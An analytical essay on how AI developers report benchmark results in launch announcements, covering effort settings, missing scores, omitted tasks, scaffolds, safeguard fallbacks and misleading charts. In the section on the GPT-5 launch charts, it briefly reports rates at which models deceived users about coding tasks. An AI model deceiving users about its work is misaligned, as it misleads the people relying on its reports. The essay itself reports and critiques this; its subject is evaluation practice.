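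The two Anthropic columns are useful to existing customers and contain the most striking changes. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on a test of simulated robotics. The two outside columns are less useful to someone choosing what to buy. Google had announced Carbon on October 28, at first giving access only to selected cybersecurity defenders, and the model was still in limited release when Anthropic published its table. Franzen notes that most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use another one, Argon. The table included no open-weight model and nothing from Meta, whose Muse Wonder cost half as much as Fable 5.2 at standard rates.

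These points don't make it unfair to include Carbon. It was Google's latest frontier model, and replacing it with the weaker model that people could buy would have made Anthropic's lead look bigger. But the table Anthropic published is closer to a comparison with the strongest models than with the available alternatives.

The OpenAI column went out of date later in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. By November 26 the new model was in first place on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) described it as the new leader but bad at software engineering, and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Anthropic's table, which predated the release, was accurate for its date, but anyone who reads it later needs to check what has come out since.

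**Effort settings.** FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's changes to open-source software are good enough for the project to accept. On this benchmark Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, Astra 42.8% and Carbon 41.1%. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 ran at its xhigh setting and Carbon at medium. The system card for Fable 5.2 has results for other settings too, and the most expensive one was not the best. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the figures for xhigh and max, while Vonk and Franzen supply the rest:

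| Model | Effort | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | 45.3% | $6.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | 45.7% | $44.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 45.5% | $12.82 |

Anthropic showed the best of at least three results for its own model. The three Fable 5.2 scores average 46.7%, so choosing the best setting after seeing the results gave a score 2.4 points above the average. A rival with only one setting to choose from would not get a similar gain. This gain is too small to explain Fable 5.2's lead of 6.3 points over Astra or 8.0 points over Carbon, and Fable 5.2 stays ahead of both at every setting in the table. But the choice of setting does change the comparison with Opus 5.5, which beats Fable 5.2 at high effort by 0.2 points and trails it at xhigh by 3.6.

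The same figures show that running every model at its maximum setting, though seemingly fair, can understate a model's performance. A competitor that did this would have spent three times as much on Fable 5.2 as it needed to and reported a score 3.4 points below the model's best.

According to Vonk, the scores in the Fable column are those of Mythos 5.2 in the cybersecurity and biology rows. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in those two fields and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. In the same rows, Anthropic labels Opus 5.5 "without safeguards".

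Anthropic had a good reason to test both Claude models without safeguards. A safeguard that blocks an answer lowers a model's score without making the model less capable, so removing the safeguards let Anthropic compare the models' abilities on equal terms. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports an extreme case from an earlier release, in which Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

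Ordinary customers can't buy that ability, though. Deutscher reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most research biology questions and many cybersecurity requests, and passes them to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. A biologist who subscribes to Fable 5.2 because of the biology row may get answers from an older model that the table doesn't include.

R&D World's June table lists Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in separate columns, and their scores also differ outside biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, but on SWE-bench Pro the gap was only 0.3 points. When a table puts both models in one column, readers can't tell how large the gap is on a given test.

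**Where the rivals' scores came from.** Anthropic probably didn't make every measurement in the table itself, though Vonk writes that it did. According to a system card note reported by Franzen, different laboratories used different tasks for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, so Mythos 5.2's lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on this test is a loose comparison. Anthropic could have given both models the same tasks if it had run them itself, so the GPT-6 Cyber score almost certainly came from OpenAI. Because Carbon's release was limited, Anthropic probably also relied on someone else for at least some of Google's scores.

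Anthropic is more specific about its robotics test, RoboDojo. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's statement that Fable 5.2 did better than other frontier models "that were run on the same harness", meaning the same scaffold. A phrase like this next to each score would settle most questions about where a table's numbers came from.

Seven rows, about half of the benchmarks, have a dash instead of a score for Astra or Carbon, so they compare Anthropic's results with those of one outside rival or none.

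A model is more likely to come first in a row when a rival's score is missing. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have equally good models, each with an equal chance of winning any row it enters. With all three in all 14 rows, Anthropic would win 14/3, or about 4.7 rows on average. If one rival is missing from seven of the rows, the average rises to 7/3 + 7/2, or about 5.8. If both are missing from those seven, it rises to 7/3 + 7, or about 9.3. The missing scores therefore make the tally of 13 out of 15 less impressive, but they can't account for it by themselves. The rows where both rivals have scores are better evidence of how the models compare. They include two coding tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. On FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, Astra 65.5% and Carbon 61.2%.

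A dash can mean that the rival never published a score, or that the developer had no access to the model, judged the available score not comparable, or had a score and chose not to print it. Readers can sometimes narrow down the reason. In Anthropic's September table for Fable 5.1, as the software company Vellum noticed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had no score on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI had published scores for the earlier GPT-5.5, 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them, against 49.8% and 57.9% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI may have stopped reporting a benchmark on which it was behind, leaving Anthropic no published score to copy. But Anthropic could test Sol, since the same table included a score for it on AutomationBench, so Anthropic could probably have filled the cell.

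R&D World's table has "NA" instead of a score for GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and for an earlier Mythos model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It has asterisks for Fable 5 in three rows where Mythos 5 has a score. Tables could distinguish "not published", "no access" and "see the related model" with separate symbols that take up no more space than a dash.

### Rows that a rival wins

Developers publish some results in which a rival model scores higher. In the Fable 5.2 table, Carbon won AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Opus 5.5 won the version of AA-Briefcase in which a judge compares two pieces of work, with an Elo rating of 1800 to 1785. That 15-point lead is close to a tie, since under the standard Elo formula it corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons.

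The second loss does Anthropic very little harm, because a customer who chooses Opus 5.5 is still Anthropic's customer. Mowshowitz, a commentator who also writes as thezvi, says Opus 5.5 was also ahead on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of occupational work that had featured in the model's launch. According to Vonk, AA-Briefcase was the only place in the November table where Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.2, so Anthropic seems to have left GDPval-AA out of it. Mowshowitz attributes both wins to the benchmarks' use of a judge to evaluate the finished work, which makes the scoring less objective. He may be right, but customers who want reports or presentations are paying for work that will also be judged as a finished product.

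In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported higher scores for OpenAI's o1 than for R1 in more than half of the table rows that had a score for both. o1 scored 75.7% to R1's 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, and 47.0% to 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. DeepSeek could accept these losses because it was giving R1's weights away, and a free model that nearly matches an expensive one is attractive even if it comes second. Anthropic, by contrast, was charging twice as much for Fable 5.2 as for Opus 5.5 and needed to show that the more expensive model was better.

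OpenAI published an even less flattering result in September 2025, when it introduced GDPval, its own test of work from 44 occupations. Experts compared the models' work with that of human professionals without knowing which was which. They judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as the professional's or better in just under half of the tasks, compared with about two in five for OpenAI's GPT-5. Because OpenAI had reported losing on its own test, later GDPval scores that favoured it were probably more believable.

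When a developer reports that its own model lost on a benchmark, the loss is good evidence that the row is fair. The developer had an incentive to find a prompt or setting that would have put its model ahead, and it either could not or did not try. The loss is weaker evidence that the rest of the table is fair, because a developer gains some trust by including one or two losses, and two losses in a 15-row table barely change the overall impression.

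### Testing a rival or copying its score

A developer that runs its own tests on a rival's model can give both models the same tasks, prompt, tools, token limit and grader, so a difference in score is more likely to come from the models. The developer can also fill every row of the table, including those for new benchmarks on which the rival has published no results. Google obtained GPT-4's score with 32 answers by running its own test.

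Identical conditions can still suit one model better than the other. A developer writes its prompts and scaffold while working with its own model, and notices when something goes wrong with that model. Epoch AI found that the scaffold alone can make a large difference on coding tests. If a token limit cuts off a rival model's answers, nobody from the rival company is there to object, and the developer has little incentive to investigate a low score that it expected or hoped for.

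Copying a rival's published score solves that problem, since the rival's own engineers had every reason to get the best out of their model, and the rival has little ground to dispute a number it published. But the rival may have used a different prompt, more attempts or other tasks, as with CyScenarioBench, and the score may describe a year-old version, as with GPT-4. Copying also lets the rival decide which of its scores appear, because competitors' tables will have dashes for any weak results it does not report.

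Sometimes a developer has no choice but to copy a rival's scores. DeepSeek copied o1's from OpenAI's reports because, it said, OpenAI's service was difficult to use from mainland China. Anthropic may have been in a similar position with Carbon. Cost matters less for large companies. At the prices in the FrontierCode results, running Fable 5.2 once each at high, xhigh and max effort would cost a total of $65.61 per task, or about $6,600 for a test of 100 tasks. That is a small expense for OpenAI or Google, but costs like these would matter to a university group that wanted to test six models on ten benchmarks.

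The two methods tend to produce opposite errors. A developer's own test of a rival is more likely to give too low a score, because of weaker tuning, while a copied score is more likely to be the best of several that the rival produced. A new model that beats a copied score has therefore usually passed the harder test, provided that the copied score is recent and both models had the same number of attempts. A narrow win over a rival that the developer tested itself deserves more doubt. A rival's win in the developer's own test, such as GPT-4's in Google's test with a plain majority vote, is hard to dismiss.

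The best solution is to print both the rival developer's published score and the score from one's own test. Google's report gave OpenAI's figure of 86.4% for GPT-4 next to Google's own measurement of 87.3% and labeled each. But Google made the mistake of leaving its own measurement out of the launch table, where most people would have seen it. A developer with room for only one number can at least say whether it ran the test itself.

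Independent leaderboards avoid the conflict of interest, and some describe what they tested more precisely than developers do. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* includes two settings in the model's full name, "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", and gives it 65 points on the company's intelligence index. Franzen reports 59 points for Carbon. These scores, from a tester that sells neither model, rank the two in the same order as most of Anthropic's table.

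Leaderboard scores can mislead when they are copied without their date. In *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, the French site Le Recul looked at comparisons of the two models in September 2026 and found that all of them repeated the same result, with Anthropic's model ahead by 66 points to 61 on an independent index. Those scores came from an outdated version of the index. On the current version, the models were tied at 53.

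The organisers may also change their methods between groups of models. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes results on the Remote Labor Index, added three models in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, while the previous leader, Opus 4.6, had completed 4.17%. The center said it had given the three new models stronger scaffolding. Their scores are comparable with one another, but some of their lead over the older models on the same chart may come from the scaffolding.

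An outside tester can also use tasks that no developer has seen or chosen. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch AI's own offices. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time.

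## What footnotes do to headline scores

Developers often use footnotes to explain the scores in a comparison table. A footnote may cover which tasks were counted, how many attempts were allowed, the scaffold, the model version, its safeguards or the source of a rival's score. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has 17 numbered notes, a few of which only cite papers. Each score in the table is the highest at any effort setting, according to an unnumbered note just above the numbered ones. Some of the conditions described in these notes hardly affect a score, but others change it by tens of points.

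### Tasks left out

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software repairs. As OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* explains, the company used only 477 of the tasks, because the solutions to the other 23 could not run on its computers. The model therefore solved about 0.546 × 477 = 260 tasks. Its score on the full benchmark depends on what it would have done with the rest:

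| Assumption about the 23 omitted tasks | Tasks solved | Score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails all of them | 260 | 52.1% |
| It solves them at the same rate as the others | 273 | 54.6% |
| It solves all of them | 283 | 56.7% |

The difference between the first and last rows equals the share of tasks left out, here 23/500 or 4.6 percentage points, whatever the model's score.

OpenAI published the 52.1% figure and listed the 23 tasks, so anyone with a suitable set-up could run them. The middle row is the best guess because OpenAI left out the tasks for technical reasons, not because the model had failed them. The omission also makes little difference to comparisons within OpenAI's own table, provided that the company left out the same tasks for every model. If all 23 counted as failures for both models, GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o would shrink from 21.4 points to 20.4.

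Comparisons between companies are less reliable. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, and Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the GPT-5 figure covers 477 tasks, while Anthropic used all 500. On the full set, GPT-5's score could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, so the published figures don't show which model did better. Epoch AI describes such omissions as fairly common and leaves out 16 tasks in its own tests. Anthropic left out 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but later fixed the problem and ran the full set, so OpenAI could probably have done the same.

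### Extra attempts

Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 had two scores on SWE-bench Verified: 62.3% for a single attempt and 70.3% for a more elaborate procedure. A footnote described the procedure:

1. The model wrote several fixes for each bug in parallel.
2. A program discarded any fix that broke the project's visible tests.
3. A scoring model ranked the remaining fixes, and Anthropic submitted the best one.

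Unlike pass@k, this method submits only one answer per task and does not use the hidden tests that decide the score. A customer could in principle do the same, but would have to pay for every attempt and find a way to rank the results. Anthropic did not state how many attempts it used.

The two scores also cover different sets of tasks. The 70.3% is for 489 tasks, and on those same tasks the model scored 63.7% with a single attempt. Counting the other 11 tasks as failures lowers the single-attempt score to 62.3% (0.637 × 489 / 500). The extra attempts therefore added 6.6 points, not the 8.0-point difference between the published scores.

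Anthropic used a similar procedure for Claude 4 in May 2025, this time on all 500 tasks. It raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. The two models scored within a point of each other under either method, but a reader who compared one model's higher score with the other's lower one would see a gap of 6.7 or 7.7 points.

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported that the model solved 88.0% of these tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. It put the lower score in the table and mentioned the higher one only in the text. However, OpenAI also has a rule of reporting results from whichever effort setting scored highest, which raises its headline scores.

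### Scaffolds, limits and graders

The largest change to a score in the Astra announcement comes from the scaffold. OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. It explained in a footnote that it had used its own scaffold, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The footnote omits the score with the benchmark's standard scaffold, which was 62.7%. Willison noted that the higher score also cost less to produce, $19,000 compared with $26,000.

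Each game takes many actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard scaffold, the model loses its reasoning after each one. OpenAI's scaffold keeps the reasoning and summarises older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI argued for these settings in July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

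OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical set-up. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, replied that its official scores use a standard approach, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. It also tested other set-ups, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment with a scaffold that let Astra write and run its own code.

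Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI's table mixes them. The 7.8% it lists for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the standard scaffold and has no footnote. The two columns therefore show a gain of 92.1 points. With the standard scaffold for both models, the gain is 54.9 points, which is still very large. OpenAI knew from its July experiment that the older model did much better with the new settings.

A limit on test length can distort a comparison between models. OpenAI's private version of ExploitBench contains 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The table lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. According to a footnote, Sol's score is "an artifact of the 300-turn limit", which real customers would not face, and the model reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's score in the table but 3.4 times the figure in the footnote.

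Other notes describe a change without giving its effect on the score. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI added a prompt telling Astra to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says that it did not optimise this prompt for the test, and the wording resembles instructions in its Codex product. But the benchmark rewards much of what the prompt specifies, and OpenAI did not publish Astra's score without it. Even with the prompt, Astra scored slightly lower than Claude Fable 5 on both versions of the test.

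The GPT-4.1 announcement has three notes on grading, all with numbers:

- **GPQA Diamond.** OpenAI changed how it extracted answers from the models' text, using a language model instead of fixed rules. This made less than a point of difference to GPT-4.1 but raised GPT-4o from about 46% to 54%. The table nevertheless lists GPT-4o at 46.0%. With the better extraction, GPT-4.1's lead is about 12 points instead of 20.
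- **MultiChallenge.** This benchmark tests whether a model follows instructions over a long conversation. OpenAI found that the standard grader, GPT-4o, often marked answers wrongly. With o3-mini as the grader, GPT-4.1 rose from 38.3% to 46.2%, but its lead over GPT-4o fell from 10.5 points to 6.3. OpenAI used the standard grader's figures in its opening, and printed both sets in the appendix for consistency with the public leaderboard.
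- **Tau-bench retail.** A second model plays the customer in this test of customer service. GPT-4.1 scored 68.0% when GPT-4o played the customer and 73.6% when GPT-4.1 did. OpenAI considered the higher score more accurate but put it in brackets.

The first two notes also show that reporting a lower score does not always mean making a more modest claim. GPT-4.1 scored nearly eight points lower on MultiChallenge with the standard grader, but its improvement over the older model looked larger.

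### A different version of the model

Meta introduced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta attributed the rating, which put Maverick in second place, to an "experimental" chat version that small print under a chart described as optimised for conversation. The model people could download was a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later.

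LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters. "Experimental" was accurate, but it usually suggests an unfinished version of a product, not a separate model that customers will not receive. Readers of the GPT-4.1 announcement could use the number of missing tasks to work out a range for the full benchmark score, but Meta's announcement gave readers no way to estimate the downloadable model's rating.

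Version differences also affect models that people can use. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI says it tested the version of Sol available in its API and two of its work products, which differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT chats. It also warns that system prompts and tools may make the tested GPT models behave slightly differently from ChatGPT. It gives no scores for the chat versions, so ChatGPT users can't check how small the differences are.

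### Safeguards and fallback models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Its system card describes them as two configurations of one model, with more safeguards on Fable. On the 66-task benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes the footnote in which Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

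The gap is between three and four tasks. If each model's standard error is about 2 points, as paddo reports, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points. The gap is 1.8 times that, so the scores alone would not rule out chance. Anthropic could see on which tasks the safeguards had activated, which is better evidence for its explanation than the size of the gap.

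paddo calls publishing the lower figure "the honest choice" and describes it as the score of the model that customers are allowed to use. That is nearly right. The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic ran the test with safeguards it has since improved, and the company says that its cyber safeguards now produce 60% fewer false alarms. Customers may therefore get better results than 55.8%.

A tester has to decide how to score a task that safeguards have stopped. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and safeguards stop 10 of them. The model solves 54 of the other 90 and would have solved 6 of the 10, while the fallback model solves 3 of the 10. Testers have used all four of these methods on Fable models:

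| Treatment of the stopped tasks | Calculation | Score | Where testers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 54/100 | 54% | Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 on OSWorld and AutomationBench |
| Grade the fallback model's answers | (54 + 3)/100 | 57% | OpenAI's test of Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional |
| Leave them out | 54/90 | 60% | Fable 5.2's results on the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard |
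| Test the model without the safeguards | (54 + 6)/100 | 60% | The Fable scores on ExploitGym in OpenAI's table, which come from Mythos |

A customer who buys Fable gets the result in the second row, because the fallback model answers when the safeguards stop a task. Counting stopped tasks as failures understates that result, and the last two methods overstate it. But when the fallback's answers are graded, part of the score belongs to another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* includes a chart showing a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, so a score there under Fable 5's name would be little evidence of Fable 5's own performance.

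OpenAI reported results on Agents' Last Exam when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI gave its model a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 and noted that the leaderboard had left out nine tasks on which Fable used a fallback. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3%, and the new model scored 5.2 points higher, or about 64.5%. If the benchmark did not change between the two results, Fable 5.2 scored about 59.0%.

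How much the nine tasks matter depends on N, the total number of tasks. Fable's score falls by 9 × 59.0/N points if they all count as failures and rises by 9 × 41.0/N if they all count as successes. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, for example, the score would fall by 1.8 points or rise by 1.2. Counting the nine tasks could erase OpenAI's lead only if the benchmark had 67 tasks or fewer and Fable had solved all nine.

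OpenAI risked little by adding this note. An older fallback model would probably have done worse than Fable on the nine tasks, so a reader who notices the omission will probably conclude that OpenAI's real lead is larger.

### The source of a rival's score

The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows how many sources a single column can have. Its footnotes give the following origins for scores in the Claude columns:

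| Benchmark | Origin of the Claude scores |
|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | The benchmark's creators, using the official settings |
| BenchCAD | A test with three modifications that Anthropic describes in its system card |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI's own test, with GPT-5.4 as the grader |
| ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym | For Fable, the scores of Mythos |
| GeneBench Pro, LifeSciBench and MedChemBench | No score for Fable, which refused most of the questions |

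OpenAI treated Anthropic's changes to benchmarks inconsistently. On OSWorld 2.0, it used the official settings instead of the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card. On BenchCAD, it accepted a modified test but did not state whether Astra was tested with the same three modifications. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 95.9% to 84.3%, and readers need Anthropic's system card to judge whether that comparison is fair.

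Some rows lack a footnote they need. OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 44.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Anthropic's own table has 42.0%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it means OpenAI did not copy the number from that table. OpenAI may have run the test itself or used an outside leaderboard.

Anthropic handled a similar problem well when it launched Claude 4. Its results table listed OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified scores, including GPT-4.1's 54.6%. A note repeated OpenAI's qualifier that those scores covered 477 tasks, and added that Anthropic's own scores covered all 500.

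### Footnotes in news reports

OpenAI put this qualifier in both the main text and a footnote of the GPT-4.1 announcement, but three news reports gave the score without mentioning the omission.

heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here* describes the benchmark as a set of 500 tasks and reports that the model solved around 55% of them. A reader would work out that GPT-4.1 had solved 275 tasks, about 15 more than OpenAI had counted. ITPro's *OpenAI wants developers using its new GPT-4.1 models* gives the exact score and explains what the benchmark tests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-4.1 series with major upgrades in coding, comprehension* also gives 54.6%, and places the model "slightly behind" those of Google and Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 7.7 points ahead with a single attempt, or 10.2 points if the tasks that each company omitted count as failures.

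OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4o by "21.4%abs", meaning 21.4 percentage points. The last report dropped another qualifier, the "abs", and called GPT-4.1 "21% better", although the model solved about 64% more tasks than GPT-4o. The report also calls GPT-4.1 27% better than GPT-4.5. That figure comes from OpenAI's opening, which claims a gain of 26.6 points, but the table at the end of the same page lists GPT-4.5 at 38.0%, only 16.6 points below GPT-4.1. OpenAI apparently made a mistake that checking the table would have caught.

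Journalists reported the score without mentioning the omission, and so did OpenAI. Its guide to writing prompts for GPT-4.1 states that the model solves 55% of the benchmark's problems, with no qualifier beside the figure.

Coverage of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was more mixed. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*, put the standard score first in the headline, then mentioned the custom software behind the higher one. The Next Web (2026) compared 99.9% with the previous model's 7.8% without noting beside the figures that they came from different scaffolds. It later published a much more critical article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after launch.

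In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) reports that OpenAI presented Astra as the likely beginning of artificial general intelligence, and that its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words in the title. Reporters therefore had a strong reason to examine the evidence. They also had a second number from ARC Prize, which published both scores on launch day. No outside organisation had done that for GPT-4.1.

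News reports can keep a qualifier without such help. Newsroom America kept OpenAI's note about the nine tasks missing from Fable 5.2's results. *OpenAI推出GPT-6.2 Astra和Sol* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), has the win over Fable 5.2 in its headline and the note in the body. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) compares the new model's score only with GPT-6 Astra's, so the note did not apply. The first two reports follow OpenAI's announcement closely, which may be why they kept the note.

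### Disclosure or cover

Developers deserve some credit for disclosing these details in footnotes, since they often leave them out. No single number suits every reader. A company that already uses OpenAI's interface may care most about the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while someone comparing models from several companies needs the 62.7%. *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* (2026), a post by the Italian company noze, accepts both figures as legitimate but objects to quoting either without its configuration.

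The opposing view is that a footnote lets a developer advertise a number it could not defend without it. Few readers will see the footnote, but the developer can point to it if someone complains. Llama 4 Maverick fits this description best. OpenAI's 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol is also hard to defend, because the company considered the number misleading and had a better one available. Putting 11.5% in the table instead would only have reduced Astra's apparent lead.

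Developers sometimes lead with the lower figure, as OpenAI did for SRE-Bench and tau-bench and Anthropic did for Fable 5.1. The objection is therefore too broad as a criticism of all footnotes, but it is right about those that give a description where the reader needs a number. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 note includes the 52.1%, so a sceptical reader can use it immediately. Its ARC-AGI-3 note mentions two changed settings but omits their effect, and the reader has to learn from ARC Prize that they made a 37-point difference.

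Putting both scores in the table is safer still. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1* reported both, adding that Mythos had run under more permissive safety settings.

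## Charts, rounding and missing error bars

Many readers of a launch announcement don't read the footnotes. They see a bar chart, a highlighted column or a phrase such as "state of the art", any of which can make a small or uncertain lead look decisive even when every printed number is correct.

### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 with a livestream in which two charts were wrong. One showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* lists the labels as 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for the older o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) adds that a bar labelled 52.8% was taller than the one labelled 69.1%. On a correct chart, GPT-5's bar would have been 8% taller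 than o3's. If OpenAI drew the GPT-5 and GPT-4o bars to the same scale, GPT-5's bar was about 2.4 times as tall as o3's.

The other chart showed how often the models deceived users about coding tasks. The labels gave 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall. OpenAI later changed GPT-5's figure to 16.5%. Since 47.4 is about 2.9 times 16.5, the bars had been right and the label wrong. Reading only the labels would therefore have misled a viewer about deception, though not about the SWE-bench results.

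The mistakes also had opposite effects, which fits carelessness better than an attempt to mislead. The SWE-bench bars exaggerated GPT-5's lead, while the wrong label made the model look slightly more deceptive than o3 when it was far less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed errors by people who "were working late and were very tired", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, and said the blog post and system card were accurate. OpenAI put corrected charts on its website but, as PC Gamer noted, left the original video on YouTube.

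### Axes, highlights and "state of the art"

An accurate chart can exaggerate too. The length of a bar is proportional to the score only if the axis starts at zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6%, a difference of about three questions out of 198. The starting point of the axis decides how large that difference looks:

| Axis starts at | Height of Astra's bar compared with Sol's |
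|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01 times |
| 90% | 1.3 times |
| 94% | 3.3 times |

Shortening an axis is reasonable when all the scores are high, because full-length bars would look identical. Dots work better than bars in that case, since readers judge a dot by its position, not its length.

Wording can make a difference look larger, just as a short axis can. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes a score of 88% on Aider polyglot, a test of code editing, as "a one-third reduction in error rate" compared with o3. This means GPT-5 failed 12% of the tasks and o3 about 18%. The same result could accurately be described as a gain of about six percentage points, which sounds much less impressive, although the reduction in errors is arguably more useful to a programmer who has to fix each one.

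Developers often print the top score in each row of a results table in bold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing written at Anthropic, points out that developers do not necessarily test whether the lead is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1, only 0.4 points separated Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, so putting Astra's score in bold would make a near-tie look like a win.

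Column order also affects which comparison readers see first. In its Astra table, OpenAI put its own older model next to the new one. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, readers see the new model's 57.9% beside the older model's 37.3% before they reach the 55.8% of the closest rival, Claude Fable 5.1.

"State of the art" means the best result so far, by any margin. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) used the phrase for the model's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 0.4 points above Claude Opus 4.1's score. Claims about a whole field are even looser. OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but at least one Claude model scored higher in three of the six rows of OpenAI's own coding table. One of those losses is weak evidence, as a narrow win would have been, because on the main FrontierCode 1.1 test Astra scored 53.3%, Opus 5 53.4% and Fable 5 53.5%.

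A better way to announce a record is to state whether the lead is statistically significant, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* did. Epoch AI called GPT-5 Pro's score of 13% on 48 very hard mathematics problems a new record and added, in the same sentence, that its one-problem lead over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was not statistically significant.

### Cost on the horizontal axis

Some charts plot score against cost, which lets a model stand out without having the highest score. A model is on the "Pareto frontier" of such a chart if no other model does at least as well for less money. Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranks an OpenAI model second on its index and says OpenAI's models make up most of the Pareto frontier. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the index, the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. A business that runs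 thousands of tasks a day may care more about that saving than about which model ranks first.

A tiny difference in score can put a model on the frontier. In the FrontierCode 2.0 results for Anthropic's models, Opus 5.5 is on the frontier only because it scored 0.2 points higher than Fable 5.2 at high effort, which cost about half as much.

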